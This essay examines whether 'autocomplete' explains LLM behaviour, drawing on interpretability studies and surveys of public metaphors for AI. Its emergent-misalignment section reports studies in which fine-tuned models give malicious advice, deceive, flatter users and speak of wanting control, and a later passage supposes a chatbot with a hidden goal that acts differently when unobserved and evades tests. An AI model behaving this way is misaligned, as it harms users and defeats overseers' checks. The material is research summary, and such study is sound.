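A large language model is a network whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers have it predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the penalty. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.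 In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by training it on good answers and partly by rewarding it for producing them.

The autocomplete account starts from the fact that a chatbot predicts the next word, as a phone keyboard does, but does so repeatedly and with far better statistics. In the strongest form of the account, the model's abilities are whatever it takes to predict text well, so its arithmetic, factual knowledge and mistakes need no separate explanations.

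The "stochastic parrot" account, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021, holds that a language model puts together sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. On this account, the model can produce sentences it hasn't seen, but only from statistics about the form of language.

Calling a language model autocomplete describes its task, and any answer fits that description, because right and wrong answers are both predicted text. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) makes this objection to purely mathematical descriptions of language models, which are correct but apply equally to an accurate diagnosis and a ludicrous one. Calling the model a parrot is easier to test because it describes how the model produces its answers. If that description is right, the answers should depend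 on which words tend to go together, not on anything like the steps of a calculation.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They built a partial copy of the model from 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which others. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the real model to check their findings.

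To add 36 and 59, the model uses two pathways at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other handles only the last digits and ends in a feature for sums that end in 5. The model needs both to reach 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The parrot account is partly right. The model has memorised, as most people have, that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. But it also uses this fact where no sum is written. The feature for adding 6 and 9 becomes active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is hard to explain if the model only remembers which year usually follows "Polymer,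 36".

The researchers also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one. A chatbot's own account is therefore poor evidence about how many causes its behaviour has.

Two studies show that the number of causes also depends on how closely one looks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines 28 neurons that compute the sum of two numbers in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and divides them into smaller circuits. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), sums in symbols, computer code and word problems share a compact core of important neurons, while the less important neurons differ more between formats. One could reasonably call this core a single mechanism for calculating sums, though it would still need other parts of the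 model to recognise when a text calls for addition.

A language model can use both memorised associations and intermediate steps to produce the same answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and uses them to reach Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a memorised shortcut working alongside these steps. Repeating memorised associations might explain the shortcut, but it doesn't explain why changing the state changes the capital.

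### Inventing a birthday

Invented facts seem much easier to explain as autocomplete, since pretraining rewards plausible continuations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining would lead models to make false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of birthdays that appear exactly once in the text to estimate how many don't appear at all. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities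 are well calibrated, which pretraining encourages. A simple database that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to all others would invent nothing, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

This supports part of the autocomplete account, because the errors come from training a model to match text. But the mathematics applies to any system that learns to match text, whether or not it works one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues consider the autocomplete view no more significant, statistically, than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

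Missing facts are only one source of error. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", although the word was in the question. This is probably because the model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word and counts correctly. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text or from questions unlike anything in it.

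After post-training, an assistant could simply admit that it doesn't know a birthday. Kalai and colleagues think that many assistants still guess because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while an honest admission scores nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, and the same guess would lose about 8 points on average:

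10% × 1 − 90% × 9 = −8

This shows that most current tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing comes from the tests. To find out, someone would have to train similar models under both scoring systems.

Lindsey and colleagues looked at what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it does or doesn't guess. Features that lead to a refusal seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Other features respond to familiar people or topics and suppress the refusal. The table shows what happened with three questions, first normally and then when the researchers changed the familiarity features.

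| Question | Model has the answer? | Familiarity features | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Yes | Active | Basketball |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | No | Not active | Refusal |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | No | Weakly active | A famous paper by other people |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Suppressed by researchers | Sometimes an expression of uncertainty |
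| Michael Batkin's sport | No | Activated by researchers | A seemingly random sport |
| Karpathy's paper | No | Suppressed by researchers | Eventually a refusal |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, so his name is familiar even though the model couldn't supply one of his papers. The error requires both a familiar name and a missing fact, which together are enough to cause it.

The multi-factor account explains why the same model named a paper for Karpathy but refused to name one for Joshua Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment. It also correctly predicts what happens when someone changes one of the factors. Autocomplete explains the choice of paper, which is a plausible guess for someone in Karpathy's field, but not why the model answered for one researcher and refused for the other.

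This explanation is still incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they mostly report the successes. So they have shown that some invented facts arise this way, but not how many.

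Researchers who look for several components may also find them too easily. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that the usual methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random settings. They recommend testing each explanation against a specific alternative. The Karpathy result does reasonably well by that standard, because a model that always guessed would not have refused the question about Batson.

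### When bad advice spreads

The best case for a single cause is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to make money quickly.

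Each kind of bad answer seems unlikely to have its own cause. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after retraining, and found one that was especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. Its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison.

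One suggested explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains. Villains are more likely than other characters to give bad advice, so training a model on bad advice would make it more likely to imitate a villain and give bad answers on other subjects too.

However, the toxic persona was only the strongest of ten features that Wang and colleagues singled out, and suppressing the others could also reduce misalignment. Reducing misalignment by suppressing one feature therefore doesn't prove that the feature is the only cause. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Among the retrained models, those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more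 likely to give users harmful advice. No model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern that any one feature produced.

Newer results also support both answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features in four open models. This was enough to make aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and to bring misaligned models almost back to normal. But training on bad examples had strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and villainous personas, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant.

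In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. These differences don't rule out a shared cause, because the same cause could have different effects in different models.

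Researchers also disagree about what the shared cause would be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that training on bad examples draws on personas the model already had. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) found that such training also damages the model's ability to keep personas distinct, which makes its answers more extreme and less consistent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for an explanation based on the training data instead of humanlike characters. Each account is based on different models and data, and Domingues and colleagues conclude that the question remains open.

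Some of the reported effects may be less general than they seem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples appeared to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but that the effect depended largely on response lengths in the training data.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) helps combine the evidence by describing persona features as gateways. A single feature leads to many processes that the model has already learned, and these produce the behaviour. On this account, the toxic persona is rather like Hummel's disease in the diamond-shaped problem, which acts through two other diseases. But it isn't a root cause, because the model learned it from pretraining text and the bad examples then strengthened it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that models with similar features may still rely on different components, so a shared feature doesn't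 prove that the later steps are the same.

The toxic persona is therefore a good explanation of why so many kinds of behaviour get worse together, but it does little to explain why one model recommends dangerous medicine while another talks about wanting control.

### Why one job does not mean one cause

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most individual neurons are easy to understand. Many researchers had thought them too muddled to study, because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what counts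 as one thing. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict their activity.

A behaviour can have several causes even if most neurons have only one job. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, each neuron could have a single arrow leaving it, and many of those arrows could lead to the same behaviour. Similarly, every gear in a clock can have a single job, and the position of the hands will still depend on all of them.

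In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less in the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons had an understandable connection to the fact, so the model's correct answer had many causes, though each was fairly simple.

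The same neuron can also help with very different facts. One neuron among Shone and Dunlap's examples promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the man who wrote the fourth Gospel. It can't fully explain either answer, because something else has to determine when "John" is appropriate.

The number of neurons involved can be large even for a single token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate, because a model can use thousands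 of neurons at once even if each has one clear job.

Queloz and Beckmann explain why it can be hard to find the causes of a language model's answer by removing components one at a time. Several groups of components may each be enough to produce the answer, so the model may still give it without a component that normally contributes. They compare the model to a jury whose members change every day, where others might have reached the same verdict if some had stayed at home.

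### One objective and many mechanisms

The autocomplete account is mainly about how a model learns, while the experiments on addition and familiarity are about what it has learned. Lindsey and colleagues compare this with evolution, which has simple basic principles but produces extremely complicated organisms. Natural selection explains why people have eyes, but a doctor who wants to know why a patient can't see has to examine the eye.

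A model's training objective can reveal little about how the model performs a task. Pretraining rewards predicting one token at a time, so Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes at the end of each line. But when they gave it a line ending in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line, and these features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers found signs of such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

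A model can plan and still be predicting the next token, because choosing a rhyme early helps it predict what comes later. Prediction is the objective, and planning and calculation can be methods of achieving it, so it is a mistake to conclude that a model can't be doing either because it is only predicting words.

An assistant's training also involves more than next-word prediction, because in post-training developers can reward an answer for qualities unrelated to how likely the text is. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment this way too, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers it had written itself. The model had no bad answers to copy, although it may well have drawn on characters it had learned to imitate in pretraining.

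The number of causes also matters in practice, because different causes need different remedies. Training text that mentions a birthday more often should help a model get it right, but it won't help much with counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Spelling out the word helps with that. New scoring rules might discourage guessing, but they wouldn't supply missing facts. Someone who knows only that all of these errors come from autocomplete can't tell which remedy to try.

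## Do these preferences help one-mechanism analogies for AI win?

These preferences might help, but no experiment appears to have tested this directly. The findings about alien diseases and hidden symptoms do predict which accounts of AI people should prefer, and several of them predict that people should prefer other accounts to "autocomplete". In the closest studies, people mostly preferred explanations of AI decisions that gave more factors or more detail.

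### What the preference for fewer causes predicts

Suppose the evidence about a chatbot's behaviour favours a multi-factor account over a one-mechanism analogy by 2:1. Someone who gave one cause the head start of about 4:1 that Lombrozo estimated from written frequencies would still favour the analogy by 2:1. The head start of about 2:1 that students showed after seeing cases would make the odds even.

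There are good reasons not to apply either figure to AI. Nobody can say how often autocomplete causes a chatbot's answer, and people already have opinions about AI but not about alien diseases. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) warns against applying findings about alien diseases to real diagnostic apps for this reason.

Knowledge may even reverse the preference. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a study in which 100 students compared larger and smaller models for classifying data. The students found the larger models easier to understand when the data was about labour, which they probably knew something about, but the smaller ones easier when it was about contact lenses. If the same is true of AI, the "autocomplete" analogy should appeal most to people who know least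 about language models.

Another difference is that Treda's two diagnoses have no cause in common, while most multi-factor accounts of AI include word prediction. The real rival to such an account is the claim that a chatbot is *just* autocomplete, which is an atheist explanation because it rules out every other cause. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that word prediction contributes to an answer and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that something else contributes too:

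| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete contributes | 90% |
| Autocomplete and something else contribute | 90% × 2/3 = 60% |
| It is just autocomplete | 90% × 1/3 = 30% |

The multi-factor account is twice as probable as "just autocomplete". But Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people tend to ignore the causes an explanation rules out. Someone who overlooks the word "just" will give the analogy a probability of 90% instead of 30%, and prefer it. This oversight seems a more likely way for the analogy to win than a fixed head start of 4:1, because it works even when people have no frequencies to combine.

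The preference for fewer causes could also help a multi-factor account. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, people's choices depended on the number of root causes. "Learning to predict text gave the model memorised facts, a way to add numbers and a way to plan rhymes" describes three mechanisms with one root cause, learning to predict text. It should seem simpler than the same three mechanisms with no common origin, and perhaps as simple as "autocomplete". Mentioning post-training would add a second root cause, which would make the account less appealing but more accurate for an assistant.

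Describing how each mechanism works should also help the multi-factor account, since Zemla and colleagues found that such information made people more willing to accept several causes. Seeing a chatbot as a social agent should help too, because people favoured one cause less strongly for social systems than for physical ones, though they still favoured it.

Whether people prefer the simpler explanation may also depend on what it says about the agent. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni asked people to judge explanations of other people's behaviour. When the explanations differed in what someone liked or disliked, people judged them partly by their simplicity and partly by how rational they made the behaviour look. When the explanations differed in what someone knew or believed, simplicity didn't seem to matter. If people judge chatbots the same way, they may resist an explanation that attributes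 two separate desires to a chatbot but accept one that attributes two false beliefs to it.

A short message can change how much people see a language model as an agent. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a video under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video attributed slightly more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions (2.8 on a seven-point scale, against 2.4 for everyone else). The machine video did not reduce these attributions. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern among 604 people nine months later. They didn't ask anyone to choose between explanations, so we don't know whether the companion video would make people accept more causes.

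### What latent scope bias predicts

Latent scope bias should favour some one-mechanism analogies over others. Suppose a chatbot gives polite answers. Someone could compare it to a parrot that repeats patterns from its training text, or to an actor that is polite only because this serves a hidden goal. Both analogies account for the polite answers, but the actor analogy also predicts that the chatbot would behave differently if it could do so unnoticed. Nobody has checked that prediction, so the bias should favour the parrot analogy.

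If the two analogies have the same prior probability and both make polite answers certain, they are equally probable. People will probably still judge the actor analogy less likely. According to the inferred evidence account, this is because they would guess that this chatbot would behave the same way when unobserved, since machines rarely have hidden goals.

In practice, people may have good reasons to think a hidden goal less probable from the start. Failed searches can also be evidence against one. If tests would reveal a hidden goal half the time and have revealed nothing, the odds should move from even to 2:1 in favour of the parrot. But if the goal included avoiding detection, the tests might reveal it only 10% of the time, and the odds should move only to 1.1:1. "Nobody has seen any sign of it" is then a weak argument, and latent scope bias would make it seem much stronger.

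Latent scope bias can also count against a multi-factor account. The account in which familiar names contribute to invented facts also predicts which names will lead to a refusal, and few people will ever check that prediction. When people compare this account with the parrot, both preferences should favour the parrot. When they compare it with the hidden goal, the preference for fewer causes should favour the hidden goal, and latent scope bias will favour whichever account makes fewer unchecked predictions.

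But people don't always reject what they can't observe. In Chen and colleagues' first study, the companion video mentioned only five of the 40 capacities on the questionnaire, and it still had an effect when the analysis left those five out. People had extended the analogy to capacities the video never mentioned. This doesn't contradict latent scope bias, because nobody offered them a narrower explanation to choose instead.

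### Do people want more factors when AI explains a decision?

The most relevant experiments come from explainable AI, a field that develops explanations for AI systems' decisions. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) tested how the number of factors in an explanation affects preference for it. Participants imagined a customer who had seen a targeted advertisement or applied for a loan, and chose whether the customer would prefer an explanation that cited three factors, such as websites the customer had visited, or one that cited six.

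The 216 people in the first study reliably preferred six factors for both kinds of decision. The second study tested only loan decisions, with 960 people. They preferred six factors in three of the four scenarios, but showed no reliable preference when the lender had refused a small loan. The researchers also varied the format of the explanations and how specific the factors were, but did so separately, so they could estimate the effect of each.

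These studies are the best evidence against a general preference for fewer factors in explanations of AI. But none of the explanations had only one factor, so the studies can't show how people respond when a single cause seems to explain everything. The explanations with six factors were also longer and more informative. All the factors contributed to a single decision, and people are more willing to accept several causes in such cases anyway.

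In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, people compared pairs of rules that a computer had learned from data. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule listed four properties, including broad gills and brown spores. In most pairs, the two rules were about equally accurate. People made 1,002 judgments of 158 pairs. They found longer rules more plausible for mushrooms and for quality of life in cities, but length made no reliable difference for films or traffic accidents.

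Some people may have misunderstood the word "and". When the researchers tested new participants on its meaning and excluded those who failed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and became somewhat weaker for mushrooms. The properties in these rules are also clues rather than causes, since brown spores may help someone recognise an edible mushroom but don't make it edible.

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, counted causes, as Lombrozo did. Their system draws conclusions about events such as fog or illegal fishing, and they shortened its explanations by removing different kinds of information. They analysed ratings from 111 members of the public, who compared a shorter and a longer explanation of the same conclusion and generally rated the longer one higher. Five defence experts mostly agreed. The main exceptions were longer explanations that added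 only repetition or common sense, such as the fact that 35 degrees is more than 25.

Much of what people liked about the longer explanations was learning why the conditions led to the conclusion. One participant, for example, valued being told why certain conditions can cause fog. This is information about a mechanism, so the result supports the prediction about mechanisms more than it supports a preference for extra causes.

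Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, report that an explanation's complexity was largely independent of how satisfying people found it. They analysed ratings by 206 people of 30 explanations, each of which described a change that would have altered an AI system's decision. However, their complexity scale ran from "too simple" to "too complex", with the ideal in the middle. Satisfied people tended to choose the middle and dissatisfied people the ends, so the overall correlation could be close to zero even if complexity matters a good deal.

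The clearest contrary evidence is from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which had 100 participants according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). Participants checked whether a system's output was consistent with an explanation. More complex explanations took them longer and left them less satisfied. New concepts and extra lines slowed them down more than longer lines did. This result may differ from those of studies that only asked for people's opinions because people who have to work through an explanation have a reason to want a short one.

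None of these studies tests whether people prefer "autocomplete" to a multi-factor account. They are about why a system reached a particular conclusion, while the analogies are about how a language model works in general.

### Is autocomplete winning?

Most Americans don't seem to think of AI as autocomplete. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 people in the United States between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They sorted the answers into 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were tools (10%), brains (10%) and search engines (9%). Autocomplete was not among the 20, although one person described a computer predicting the next word.

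The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% during the study. People compared AI more often with teachers, friends and assistants, and less often with computers, search engines and mirrors. A friend is a single thing but acts for many reasons, so the public was, if anything, moving away from one-mechanism analogies. A preference for fewer causes would not predict this change. But Cheng and colleagues asked for a single metaphor, so we can't tell from their results whether people would have preferred an account with several factors.

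A later survey asked about autocomplete more directly. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reports the results:

| What the chatbot is doing | Chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next | 28% |
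| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a human | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the next-word answer. All four answers describe one mechanism, so the survey can't show whether people prefer one mechanism to several. For the same reason, the number of mechanisms can't explain why more people chose database lookup than word prediction.

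### Other reasons for an analogy's success

Familiarity may be one reason one-mechanism analogies for AI win. People who use search engines every day are used to typing a question and receiving a stored answer. Phone users have seen autocomplete work, which gives that analogy a similar advantage over a multi-factor account.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) cites research by Koehler, who found that giving people an explanation for a claim makes them think the claim is more likely to be true. The effect is stronger when the explanation resembles earlier ones. Someone who has heard that chatbots invent facts because they are autocomplete may therefore be more easily convinced that this is also why chatbots make mistakes in arithmetic.

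The "autocomplete" analogy is also easy to repeat. Endress (2022, *In defense of epicycles*) argues that people prefer "simpler" hypotheses only when they are also easier to process, and that such theories may spread because people pass them on more readily. As a made-up example, suppose each person has a 90% chance of repeating the analogy correctly and a 60% chance of repeating the multi-factor account correctly. After five retellings, the analogy has a 59% chance of surviving intact and the multi-factor account an 8% chance. The analogy could therefore become far more common even if everyone who heard both found them equally good.

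People may also choose an analogy for its effect on others. In Chen and colleagues' first study, participants who saw language models presented as tools trusted the models' answers more than those who saw them presented as companions (4.8 against 4.3 out of 7). Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less, though their distrust may have come first. A company that wants to reassure its customers and a critic who wants to deflate the company's claims could both have reasons to say "it's just autocomplete", whatever they think of the evidence. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* similarly warns that AI systems themselves could persuade people with simple, plausible explanations that are probably wrong. No one seems to have measured how much such motives have helped any analogy for AI spread.

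People may also look for the cause inside the thing they are explaining. Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian (2025), in *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted in early scientific*, examined major changes of explanation in the history of Western science. Early explanations tended to rely on a thing's inherent properties, and later ones gave more weight to its context and its relations to other things. They found the same bias in seven experiments with 1,673 adults and children and in two with 275 scientists from leading departments. They attribute it to limits on attention and memory, which narrow the range of hypotheses people consider at first.

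This bias towards inherent properties could easily look like a preference for fewer causes, because "autocomplete" describes what a language model is, while multi-factor accounts often add things outside the model, such as tests that reward guessing. The two preferences can be told apart when both explanations have one cause. If people are choosing between "it guesses because it is autocomplete" and "it guesses because the tests reward guessing", only the bias towards inherent properties would favour autocomplete. The scientists showed this bias too, so expertise may not protect much against it when a phenomenon is new.

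### An experiment that could separate the reasons

Researchers could start with an invented chatbot, so that they would know which explanation was more probable. Suppose the chatbot makes up book titles and repeats its own sentences. Fault A always causes both problems, fault B causes only the made-up titles, and fault C causes only the repetition. Engineers have inspected 1,000 similar chatbots and found A in 100, B in 400 and C in 500. The faults are independent of one another, so about 200 chatbots should have both B and C:

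1,000 × 40% × 50% = 200

B and C together are therefore twice as probable as A. One group would choose between A and this pair. Another group would choose between A and a fault D, which causes both problems and affects 200 chatbots. Neither group would hear about the other's alternative to A. The odds against A are 2:1 in both groups, but only the first group's alternative has two causes. If more people chose A in the first group than in the second, the reason could be either the number of causes or the difficulty of the multiplication. A third group would therefore choose between A and the pair after also being told that 200 chatbots have both B and C.

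The researchers would vary the other features independently, so that each combination appeared equally often:

| Feature | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One explanation has an extra sentence about when engineers first recorded the fault | Causes and mechanisms |
| Familiarity | Fault A is called "autocomplete mode" or has an invented name | The description of what it does |
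| Mechanism detail | The explanations include how the faults work or background of the same length | Causes and length |
| Latent scope | Fault A also slows the chatbot's replies, or it doesn't | The odds, because nobody knows how fast the replies were |
| Location | Fault A is in the model or in the website around it | Causes and frequencies |

The reply times would have to be missing for a reason unrelated to the faults, such as a power cut that erased every chatbot's records. When the explanations include mechanisms, the description of how A works should be as long as the descriptions of B and C combined. Otherwise the two-cause explanation would also be longer.

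Each participant should see only one problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, such as 60% against 50%, the study would need about 385 people in each of the three groups, or about 1,150 in total. The same sample would be enough to estimate the average effect of each feature in the table. Testing whether the features change one another's effects would take many more people.

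If the number of causes matters in itself, A should do better against B and C than against D, even with an invented name, explanations of equal length and a stated joint frequency. If familiarity matters instead, the name "autocomplete mode" should help A as much against D as against B and C. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* gives some reason to expect that any effect of the number of causes will shrink when the wording is equally accessible. The researchers could also ask participants a week later to explain the chatbot's problems from memory, which would show whether an explanation with one cause is easier to pass on.

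A follow-up could show people a real chatbot's behaviour and ask them how probable it is that the cause is "autocomplete", and how probable it is that the cause is "just autocomplete". Nobody knows the correct probabilities, but if people who think other causes are also likely gave both claims the same probability, they would be overlooking that "just" rules those causes out.
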